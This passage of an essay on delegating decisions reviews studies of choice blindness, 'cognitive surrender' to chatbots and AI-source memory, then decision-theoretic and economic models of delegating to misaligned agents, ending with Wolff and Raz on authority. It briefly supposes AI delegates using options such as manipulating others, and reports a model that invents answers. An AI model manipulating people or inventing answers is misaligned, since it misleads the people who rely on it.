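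So it would be too much to expect people to know everyone behind a delegate. It seems enough to know the one they could question or replace, and roughly what kind of thing it is.

Keeping track of how much one has delegated is harder, because the amount can grow. Nguyen's example is a fitness tracker, which can change why people exercise. A woman might buy one to count her steps and find, a few months later, that she picks her walks for the number of steps and no longer for the view. She knowingly delegated the counting, but she now also relies on the tracker to judge which walks are good. Nguyen calls people gullible if they build new technology into their lives without considering what it may change.

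### Is being able to notice enough?

It seems too weak to require only that a person could notice the delegate, because people can notice almost anything if someone asks them the right question, and usually nobody asks. The driver would meet this requirement, since if someone asked her who chose the route, she would probably say after a moment that the satnav did. On Nguyen's account, trust makes noticing less likely, because a trusting person tends to deflect the doubts that would make her look.

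A better requirement is that ordinary signs of trouble would lead her to ask. The climber who no longer thinks about her rope will still stop when she sees it has frayed. If the driver sits in the same traffic jam every morning for a month and never wonders about the route, she has abdicated, if only over something small. Smaller signs should be enough to make her ask when the stakes are higher or the decision is hard to reverse, as with surgery.

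She also has to get the answer right when she does ask, and people can be surprisingly bad at this. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They gave 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of the fifteen rounds they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one.

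Participants spotted only about 13% of the swaps at the time, or at most about 26% counting those who later said they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. One participant said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% later said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

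The researchers call this choice blindness, and they have also found it outside the laboratory. In a 2010 study, supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked a favourite, and then sampled it again. When the researchers secretly gave them the other one instead, they noticed no more than a third of the time. In 2012 the same group gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and secretly reversed two of their answers. When the participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

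These people had made a choice and were deceived by an experimenter about what it was, but they had not delegated anything. Most of the choices mattered very little, and a patient would presumably notice if a nurse swapped his consent form for surgery with one for radiotherapy. But the experiments show that being able to give reasons for a choice is poor evidence of having made it. Asking a patient which alternatives he considered, and when he ruled them out, is probably a better way to find out whether he really chose surgery than asking him why surgery is best.

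### Cognitive surrender

Johansson and Hall used a conjuring trick to confuse people about their own choices, but people who consult AI systems might become confused without any trick. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were one's own. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person gives a tool part of the work but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

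Three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants left the chatbot closed on nearly half of the puzzles.

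| Puzzles solved | Without chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no reward | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

In Study 1, a separate group of participants had no chatbot. In the other two studies, everyone had a chatbot for all but one puzzle, and the last two columns include only the people who opened it at least twice.

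In Study 1, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by nearly 15 when it was wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, participants who opened the chat followed a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers, 73.2%. They rejected another 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and they rejected the remaining 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong.

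These rates make the chatbot look more influential than it was. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of its influence. If the chatbot made no difference when participants left it closed, the whole 14-point fall in Study 1 comes from the 53% of puzzles on which they opened it, which implies a fall of about 27 points on those puzzles.

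Time pressure made everyone less accurate, but hurried people whose chatbot was right still did much better than unhurried people working alone. Time pressure did not clearly make people more willing to follow wrong advice, but hurried people were less likely to find the right answer when they rejected the chatbot's.

In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, but they still followed most of it. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

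Using the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 77 out of 100 with the chatbot available and 65 without it, and it did not reliably fall as participants got more wrong answers. In Study 3, participants rated each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were generally less likely to.

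### Did the participants know?

Shaw and Nave write that people who surrender "may not know when or why they have deferred". They also suggest that people may come to mistake the AI's reasoning for their own. The experiments test neither idea. Participants opened a chatbot, read its answer and typed their own into a box, so most could presumably have said where their answer came from if asked a minute later.

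Their higher confidence doesn't show that they were confused about this. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary becomes more confident about how to spell it without thinking that she worked out the spelling herself. Participants rated their confidence in their answers, and they could have been sure of an answer because they thought ChatGPT was good at puzzles.

Shaw and Nave also infer how people were thinking from what they answered. Their experiments have no measure that separates a careless reader from a careful one who made a mistake. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation closely, checked it and found it convincing counts as having surrendered if the answer was wrong, while one who rejected it on a hunch and happened to be right counts as having offloaded.

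It may also have been reasonable to trust the chatbot. ChatGPT usually solves such puzzles, and participants had no reason to suspect that someone had instructed it to fail. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the other system is better. A participant who thought, "It's better at this than I am, so I'll use its answer," would be delegating knowingly and for a good reason.

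This defence is weaker for the people who received feedback in Study 3. After making several mistakes by following the chatbot, they had some evidence that it was unreliable, yet they still followed more than half of its wrong answers. But they had only seven puzzles in which to learn this.

The experiments give good evidence that people often fail to tell an AI system's good answers from its bad ones, and that they don't feel less confident when they fail. Measures of appropriate reliance are designed to capture this failure by considering right and wrong advice together. The experiments give much less evidence that people don't know they have deferred.

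### A chatbot that is usually wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible trust by using an AI model that was nearly always wrong. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Such details rarely appear in writing, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to make up an answer.

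The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer, whether by saying "I don't know", leaving the box blank or typing nonsense. In the studies with money at stake, some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Declined to answer | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
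| Study 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3: reminders of the money at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4: AI answers appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right across the studies, and people with it got 9.2%. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in Study 2, the only study that measured it.

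Having money at stake helped a little in Study 2. Participants with money at stake asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions and got 17% right, compared with 5.4 and 10% for those without. AI sharply reduced people's willingness to say "I don't know", whether or not a mistake cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on that willingness, but they found no sign of this.

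They conclude too quickly, from the tool's unreliability, that participants were not delegating sensibly. Whether it is sensible to trust a tool depends on what one knows about it, and unless someone had warned the participants, they could reasonably have expected an AI system to answer questions about films correctly. Newer models would have given them better advice. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people become as unwilling to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

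The effect of money is better evidence against the participants. Everyone could get the same advice, but people asked for it less and did better when mistakes cost them 10 cents. Some participants must have had doubts that they didn't bother to act on when mistakes cost them nothing.

The experiments are most useful for showing that people may delegate more than they intend to. Someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform must first decide whether she knows enough to answer, and then decide what to say. A participant who asked the AI for a colour probably thought she was getting help only with the second decision. But once she saw the AI's answer, she almost never declined to give one herself, so the AI had in effect made the first decision too. In Study 4, this happened even though participants hadn't asked the AI for anything.

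People don't always defer so readily. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in older research people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, when moving halfway would have been more accurate. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes another recent study in which people underused good advice.

### A week later

People who know they are using AI may not remember it for long. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The AI Memory Gap* by giving 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They asked for five ideas on each problem, in a few keywords, and then a sentence about each idea. Participants did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, from which they had to copy and paste the ideas.

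About a week later, the researchers showed the participants the sentences, mixed with new ones, and asked where each idea and each sentence had come from. Fewer than one in ten participants had guessed there would be a memory test.

| Who did what | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person had the idea and wrote the sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI supplied the idea, person wrote the sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
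| Person had the idea, AI helped write the sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI helped with both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had taken an idea from the chatbot and written it up themselves remembered it as their own more than half the time. They were no less confident when they were wrong, and rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 on average. People also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot with about a third of the ideas that were their own but that it had helped them put into a sentence.

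Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimate that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. People who had forgotten tended to guess that the idea was theirs and that the AI had helped with the sentence. This makes some sense, because writing about an idea makes it feel familiar, while a fluent sentence looks like something a chatbot would produce. The researchers also showed people only the sentences again, not the ideas, which may have made the source of the ideas harder to remember.

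This is much closer to not knowing that one has deferred than anything Shaw and Nave measured. But the participants were paid to work on problems a researcher had given them, and had little reason to care who thought of what. They couldn't look at their old chats, as people often can in real life. They also made the final choice of every idea, so the experiment doesn't cover cases in which the AI decides by itself.

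Many people use chatbots in the way that led to the worst memory. A patient might ask one what to consider before choosing a treatment for prostate cancer, then write his own notes for the appointment. Suppose the chatbot mentions that some men find repeated biopsies hard to bear. A week later he tells his urologist that this worries him most, and she takes it as a fact about him.

The concern may be his own by then. People get most of their ideas from elsewhere, and forgetting the source does not make an idea any less theirs. Christman's test would count the concern as his if he still cared about biopsies after learning where the thought came from. But once he has forgotten the source, he can no longer correct for its bias. If he reads next month that the chatbot exaggerates how unpleasant biopsies are, he won't know that this is a reason to reconsider.

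Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing software keep a record of who contributed what, because people can't reliably disclose what they don't remember. They note that a court may ask a lawyer months after a filing which parts an AI system wrote. Such a record would show the patient that the chatbot brought up biopsies first, but not whether he would have thought of them anyway.

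## When handing over a decision gives better results

A patient can freely choose to delegate a decision, know exactly what he has handed over, and still get a worse result than if he had decided alone, because his delegate may be incompetent or may be working for someone else's benefit. Decision theorists compare the result a person can expect from deciding alone with the result she can expect from a delegate, who may know more but may want something different.

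### A break-even point

Take an investor who has to pick the better of two funds every year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Alone, she picks the better fund 60% of the time. Her adviser picks it 85% of the time when he is trying to serve her, but only 40% of the time when he is after a commission. Let b be the share of years in which he is after the commission. If she leaves the choice to him, the share of years in which she gets the better fund is

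0.85 × (1 − b) + 0.40 × b = 0.85 − 0.45b

She does better by delegating as long as this is more than 0.60, which requires b to be below 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. An adviser who puts his own interests first every other year would still pick better than she does.

Whether she should delegate depends heavily on how good her own judgment is. If she were right 80% of the time, she should delegate only if he put his own interests first in fewer than about 11% of years. People who know a subject well therefore need a more loyal delegate than people who don't.

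Whether she gets better results by deferring also depends on when the adviser puts himself first. Suppose he does so in only 40% of years, but she has three times as much to invest in those years. His advice is then right for 55% of the money she invests, and she would do better deciding alone. This is plausible because an adviser has most to gain from a bad recommendation when the most money is involved.

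She doesn't need to know b exactly. If she thinks he is equally likely to be a mostly honest adviser (b = 10%) or a mostly dishonest one (b = 90%), she can expect him to be right 62.5% of the time, so delegating is still slightly better. If she could first find out which kind he is, she would delegate only to the honest kind and get the better fund about 70% of the time, so it would be worth spending something to check him.

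### Trusting a delegate with every decision

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a more general treatment, with AI systems in mind, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They consider how accurate a delegate's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options it has and therefore the problems it will face. They assume that principal and delegate both assign probabilities to everything relevant and pick the option with the highest expected payoff. Neither people nor AI systems reliably behave like this, so the results serve only as a benchmark for good delegation.

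The simplest case is a delegate who shares the principal's values and differs only in beliefs. Ω is the set of states the world might be in, and π is the principal's probabilities for them. In each state ω the delegate has his own probabilities, Pω. Since the principal doesn't know which state she is in, she doesn't know exactly what he believes. Let X be any quantity that depends on the state, such as the price a house will fetch. E(X) is the delegate's expectation of X, and Eπ(X) is the principal's.

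The principal totally trusts the delegate if, for every quantity X and every number t,

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

The vertical bar means "on learning that". If she learns that he expects the house to fetch at least £300,000, she expects at least £300,000 too. The same holds for every other quantity and amount.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues proved in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that total trust is equivalent to being willing to let the delegate make any decision, using his probabilities and the principal's values. They compare this to giving him power of attorney.

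A principal without total trust in an expert would want to keep at least one decision. Suppose a shop owner has a consultant who will value her shop at either £50,000 or £100,000. If he values it at £100,000, she would expect it to be worth only £80,000, because she thinks his high valuations are too optimistic. Someone offers her £90,000 for it. If she delegates the decision, the consultant will keep the shop whenever he values it at £100,000, leaving her with a shop worth £80,000 on average when she could have had £90,000. She would do better to accept the offer without involving him. Whenever a principal lacks total trust, someone can construct an offer like this.

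Herrmann and colleagues give a small example in which total trust holds. There are two possible states, a and b, which we can picture as a pipe leaking behind the kitchen wall or behind the bathroom wall. The principal gives each a probability of 0.5. The delegate is 80% sure of a when a is true, and 90% sure of b when b is true. Opening the right wall is worth 1, and opening the wrong one is worth −1.

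The principal expects 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from opening either wall. If the leak is in the kitchen, the delegate expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the kitchen wall and −0.6 from the bathroom wall, so he opens the kitchen wall. If it is in the bathroom, he expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from the kitchen wall and 0.8 from the bathroom wall, so he opens the bathroom wall. Because he is right in both cases, the principal can expect 1 if she delegates and 0 if she doesn't.

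She doesn't have to copy his opinions. If she heard he was 80% sure the leak was in the kitchen, she would be certain of it, because he only says 80% when the leak is there. Older theories of deference required people to adopt the expert's probabilities exactly. Dorst and colleagues reject this requirement because it rules out deferring to experts who are unsure whether their own judgement is the right one to follow, as sensible experts often are.

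They also reject a popular weaker rule, because it lets a person count as deferring to somebody who is always wrong. If the delegate were 80% sure the leak was in the bathroom whenever it was in the kitchen, and 80% sure it was in the kitchen whenever it was in the bathroom, he would open the wrong wall every time. The principal could still satisfy the weaker rule, but she could not totally trust him.

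Total trust can also be stated in terms of accuracy rather than decisions. A principal totally trusts a delegate exactly when she expects his estimates to be at least as accurate as hers by every reasonable measure. One measure is not enough, since a delegate can do well on it and still make decisions she would regret.

Few real delegates meet this standard on every subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

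### One kind of decision at a time

A delegate with different values has to meet an even harder test. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal can be willing to delegate every decision only if the delegate shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning everything about his beliefs and values.

If someone hands an expert a wide enough set of decisions, it will include one in which a small difference in what they care about changes the choice. Suppose a urologist cares slightly less than her patient does about urinary leakage. For most tumours they would choose the same treatment. But if she makes every decision for him, sooner or later two treatments will be so close that this small difference decides the choice, and she will pick the wrong one for him. If he had asked her only whether to treat a tumour that plainly needed treatment, the difference would have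 done no harm.

The same thing can happen when values are identical but beliefs differ, as Herrmann and colleagues show with a bet on rain. A ticket is sold at some price and pays £1 if it rains. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The delegate will forecast either 60% or 40%, and the principal believes he is far too cautious. She thinks it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%.

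The table shows her expected winnings at three prices. The last column adds a case the theorems don't cover, in which she hears his forecast and then decides for herself.

| Price of the ticket | She decides alone | He decides | She hears his forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30p | 20p | 20p | 35p |
| 50p | 0p | 25p | 25p |
| 90p | 0p | 0p | 5p |

At 90p he never buys, because he is never more than 60% sure of rain. After a forecast of 60% she would want him to buy, since she would be certain of winning. But she would not have bought at that price on her own, so she loses nothing by leaving the decision to him. She loses nothing at any other price either, and she gains at prices between 40p and 60p. She should delegate if he will handle only these bets.

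In a stranger bet, the ticket costs 90p, but the seller cancels the sale unless the forecast is 60%. The principal would buy this ticket without hearing the forecast, because she is sure to win whenever the sale goes ahead. The delegate would turn it down. Once bets like this can come up, she has a reason not to leave everything to him. The general proof also constructs a decision that matters only when the two disagree.

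According to Herrmann and colleagues, a principal needs "near-perfect alignment" to give a delegate an unlimited mandate. No real delegate handles every conceivable decision, and the paper does not show how quickly the principal's tolerance for misalignment shrinks as a limited mandate grows. Still, the theorem gives a reason to worry more about an AI system that runs somebody's whole life than about one that only books trains, even if both have the same faults.

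When the mandate is narrow, the principal has to weigh the delegate's knowledge against his differing interests, as the investor did. In another example from the same paper, Alice can open or leave shut a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she decides alone, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Before deciding, Bob can learn one of the amounts that isn't in the box. But if he opens it, he is equally likely to receive 4 more than Alice or 3 less, so he is sometimes too keen to open it and sometimes too reluctant.

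If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, his information would raise her average from 2.00 to 2.33. His own incentives bring it down to 1.92. She should decide for herself, but only just, and slightly better information or slightly weaker temptations would reverse the answer. (The paper reports a wider gap, because its total leaves out two of the cases in which Bob decides correctly.)

### A delegate with more options

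Bob and Alice faced the same box, but in practice a delegate may face different problems from the ones the principal would have faced. A good estate agent, for example, hears about houses before they reach the market. Herrmann and colleagues expect this difference to matter especially for AI systems, which may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others, and may get into situations people would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

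They therefore use one set of probabilities, μself, for the problems the principal would face if she kept the decision, and another, μdelegate, for the problems the delegate would face. The principal should compare how well she would do under μself with how well the delegate would do under μdelegate.

In an example that shows the effect of reach alone, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three and two more.

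| Box | Possible contents | Average if opened | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0.00 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Bob only |

Neither would open box 3. If each comes across one of their boxes at random, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.90, although he is no wiser. She could pay him a fee of 1 each time and still come out ahead.

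Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that subtracts a decision-maker's gains from their losses, where losses include the money they missed by leaving a good box shut. This score penalizes caution more than average winnings do, so the two measures could give different results in other examples. Average winnings seem the better measure for someone who only cares about the payoff.

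In an extreme case, Alice should delegate even to someone who is trying to give her as little as possible, provided that his worst option is better for her than her own best one. But a delegate's wider range of options can also make delegation much more dangerous. A clumsy assistant who can only draft emails will do little damage. If he can also send them, sign contracts and move money, Alice has to consider much worse outcomes than any she would have caused herself, even if his judgement hasn't changed.

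### Why not just ask?

In the rain example, the principal did best when she heard the forecast and then decided for herself. If information were free and delegates always honest, this would be true in general, because she could always follow the delegate's recommendation and would sometimes improve on it. Delegation would then only save her time. Economists have found two further reasons to delegate a decision.

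Handing over a decision can give better results partly because people work harder when nobody can overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who knows little about a project can overrule her employee, but she usually approves his proposal for fear of picking something worse, so he has the real authority. Many patients are probably in her position when they sign the consent form for a treatment their urologist has chosen.

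Suppose the best available project is worth 100 to the boss, and the employee's favourite is worth 70 to her on average. (These numbers are invented too, but the calculation follows Aghion and Tirole's model.) She has a 30% chance of finding out which projects are good, and he has a 50% chance. If she keeps the final say, she picks her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts his, which gives

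0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 70 = 54.5

If she hands over the decision and nothing else changes, he picks his favourite when he is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion, which gives

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 50

So far she has only lost control. But once he knows she can't overrule him, he has more reason to investigate, and she has less. If his chance of being informed rises to 75% and hers falls to 20%, she gets 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 = 57.5 on average, and she spends less time investigating. This argument applies more to employees than to software, which presumably searches just as carefully when someone might reject what it finds.

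In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss is more likely to hand over a decision if it matters little to her and a lot to the employee, or if she can trust him to want roughly what she wants. She keeps the decisions she already understands well. Shared interests can also make keeping a decision more attractive to her, because an employee who trusts her to look after him is happier to let her decide.

The other reason is that people slant their advice. A department head might want to spend slightly more than his boss would if she knew what he knows. If she followed his advice exactly, he would exaggerate a little. She expects this and marks his figure down, so he exaggerates more, until she can believe only vague statements such as "we need a lot this year". If she gives him the budget instead, he uses everything he knows and overspends slightly. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein,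 2002) shows that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed person than by asking his advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with her own uncertainty.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is in tension with the case for making every delegation revocable. But as Herrmann and colleagues point out, in models like these the principal knows how far the delegate's interests differ from hers, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Someone who might be badly wrong about a delegate has a good reason to keep a veto, even if it makes an honest delegate a little less useful.

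There is some evidence that people adjust how much they delegate. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013) surveys research on companies and concludes that shared preferences, which researchers measure indirectly through trust, help to explain how much firms delegate. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that tested the idea with 466 participants. A manager and a worker had to settle on one of three projects, and only the worker knew which would pay best. They usually wanted the same project, but in some rounds their interests were opposed. In one part, managers had to delegate but could forbid some projects.

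| Chance that interests agree | Number of projects it was best to allow | Managers who allowed that number | Managers who allowed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 66% | 66% |
| 60% | 2 | 64% | 14% |
| 40% | 1 | 42% | 13% |

Managers rightly gave workers less freedom when they had less reason to trust them, though most still gave too much when interests agreed 40% of the time. In another part, managers could choose between delegating and keeping the decision after hearing a message from the worker. Their choice did not clearly depend on how often interests agreed, and they often kept control. This was less of a mistake than Dessein's result might suggest, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they had something to gain. Dessein's result also doesn't extend to every setting where the manager can't tell whether there is a conflict.

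A principal can use a delegate she only partly trusts by limiting his options. She can then benefit from his knowledge and rule out the choices that would hurt her most, without checking each decision.

### When there are no good numbers

All these calculations need probabilities. The investor had to estimate how often her adviser puts himself first, and Herrmann and colleagues' principal needs a probability for every combination of beliefs and values the delegate might have. A patient might find some basis for such numbers if the surgeon has done a thousand operations, but he may find none for a new AI system or for any delegate who has never faced a similar decision.

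Suppose the investor can only say that her adviser puts his own interests first in between 20% and 80% of years. Then he is right between 49% and 76% of the time, a range that includes her own 60%. She should delegate if she takes the middle of the range, but not if she wants to guard against the worst case. A strict Bayesian would tell her to act on her best guess, and she does have to act somehow. But two people with the same evidence could make different guesses and reach opposite conclusions, and the formula can't show which is right.

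In that position it seems sensible to start with decisions that are small, frequent and easy to reverse. In simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who repeatedly chose between deciding and delegating generally learned which was better, as long as the payoffs didn't vary too much. They add that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. A man who needs one prostate operation can't try several surgeons and compare the results. A delegate may also behave well over small sums and badly over large ones, so a good record with small decisions is weaker evidence than it seems of how the delegate will handle large ones.

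### Many people, one delegate

The investor's calculation covers only her own results. That is reasonable if she is the adviser's only client, but millions of people may use the same AI system, and if it makes a mistake, they may all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose a thousand banks must each decide whether a new kind of loan is safe. Each bank's own analysts are right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. An AI system is right 85% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Each bank is more likely to be right if it uses the system. If they all rely on their analysts, about 200 banks will get it wrong, and almost never more than 240. If they all use the system, there is an 85% chance that they all get it right and a 15% chance that they all get it wrong.

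The average number of mistakes falls from 200 to 150, which would be an improvement for decisions like choosing a film, where it doesn't matter whether a thousand people have their bad evenings on the same night. Simultaneous failures matter a great deal for banks, because the other banks can absorb 200 failures much more easily than anyone can absorb a thousand. No single bank has a reason to take full account of this risk, because its own decision to use the system hardly changes the risk.

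People also lose a way of checking each other. Suppose a patient asks three doctors who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent. If he follows the majority, he will be right about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the system. But if all three doctors repeat the system's answer, he will be right only 85% of the time, and their agreement will make him more confident than he should be.

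*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models companies that rank job applicants. It shows that a shared algorithm can be more accurate than any company's own method and still lead to worse hiring overall once every company uses it, even without a crisis or an unusual error.

A person does nothing wrong by delegating to a popular system, and it may be her best choice. Regulators or professional bodies are better placed to keep some variety, for example by requiring hospitals to get a second opinion from an independent source.

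### What people pay to decide for themselves

The calculations also leave out any value the investor places on choosing the fund herself, because they measure only whether she gets the better one.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment that measured how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from its outcome. Participants could choose a project themselves or delegate the choice to a partner, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner to delegate. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble with known chances and prizes. The researchers later offered participants the same gambles with no partner or decision attached, and asked how much each was worth to them.

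On average, participants valued the gamble that matched delegation about 17% more than the other one. If they had cared only about the money, they would have valued the two equally. Most participants had, to some extent, been turning down better gambles to keep control.

In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) use experiments in France and Japan to study why people want to keep a decision. People might enjoy power, want to be independent of others, or want to rely on themselves. Participants in both countries put a significant value on control, and self-reliance was the only motive that had a significant effect.

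If the premium were 17%, the investor's adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time, up from 60%, for her to delegate. She could therefore accept self-serving choices in only about 33% of years, down from 56%.

Whether she should add this premium depends on why she wants to keep the decision. If she enjoys choosing funds, the enjoyment is a real benefit, and she is entitled to pay for it as she would for any other hobby. But if she overrates herself, or would be more annoyed to lose money through someone else's mistake than through her own, she may later wish she had delegated. The experiments show that people give up money for control, but not that they are glad afterwards.

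For some people the premium is negative. Sunstein's friend would probably have paid not to choose the restaurant, and a patient who torments himself over decisions might accept a slightly worse treatment to avoid choosing it himself. The premium surely also depends on the decision. Choosing between gambles in a laboratory is very different from choosing a husband or a religion, which many people would refuse to delegate however good the delegate was.

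## Letting another's judgement replace one's own

A patient who asks his urologist to choose a treatment, then goes through all the arguments himself before accepting her choice, gains little by asking. To delegate the decision, he must let her judgement replace his own. Philosophers disagree about whether he can do this and still govern himself. They also disagree about whether someone who learns what an expert believes should set her own opinion aside or combine it with the expert's.

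### Wolff's challenge

Robert Paul Wolff recalls in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that he told a class at Columbia University he would show how a state's authority could be compatible with its citizens' autonomy. Halfway through the term he had to admit that he couldn't. He came to think that hardly any state could have such authority.

In his view, anyone with free will and reason has a duty to take responsibility for what they do. This involves finding out facts, examining motives, predicting results and criticising principles. A responsible person may listen to advice, but he decides for himself whether it is good. He learns about his duties by following the argument, as mathematicians learn from each other, rather than by taking someone's word, as people do when an explorer describes places they have never seen.

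For Wolff, to obey someone is to do what she says because she says it. A passenger on a sinking ship may follow the captain's orders only because disorder would cost lives. He isn't obeying, since he would do the same if everyone were following another passenger instead. A person who obeys accepts a command as final without trying to find out whether it is good or wise. He is still responsible for what he does, but he has forfeited his autonomy.

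One of Wolff's examples is a man who puts himself in his doctor's hands. Wolff grants that this is reasonable, and even wonders whether refusing is ever reasonable in a world of technical expertise. But he thinks the patient still gives up something that people have a duty to keep wherever they can. He thinks this duty even requires American citizens to learn enough science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy.

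Another of Wolff's examples suggests how the patient could defer and still keep his autonomy. Suppose the members of a community vote unanimously to settle economic disputes by compulsory arbitration. A member who later loses a case has to accept the ruling, but Wolff thinks he keeps his autonomy because the principles behind the ruling come from his own will. A patient who tells his urologist which side effects he minds most, and asks her to choose on that basis, has done something similar. On this reading, he forfeits his autonomy only if he asks her to choose without giving her any priorities of his own to apply.

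Wolff might not accept the comparison. He doubts that voters have to obey a law merely because their representative voted for it, when neither they nor the representative had foreseen the question. A urologist also has to decide things that her patient did not foresee.

### Raz's reply

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz defends an account he first offered in the 1980s of how people who follow an authority can be acting on their own reasons. He calls it the service conception because it treats authorities as existing to serve the people who follow them.

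He starts with his dependence thesis, that an authority should decide mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The patient's reasons include his wish to live, how treatment would affect his bladder and sex life, and how well he would sleep with an untreated tumour. If the urologist picks surgery because a trainee needs the practice, she is not deciding on the patient's reasons.

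According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that a person has authority over someone else is to show that the other person would comply better with his own reasons by accepting her instructions as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This resembles the investor's comparison of her own record with her adviser's, but it covers reasons of every kind, not only financial ones.

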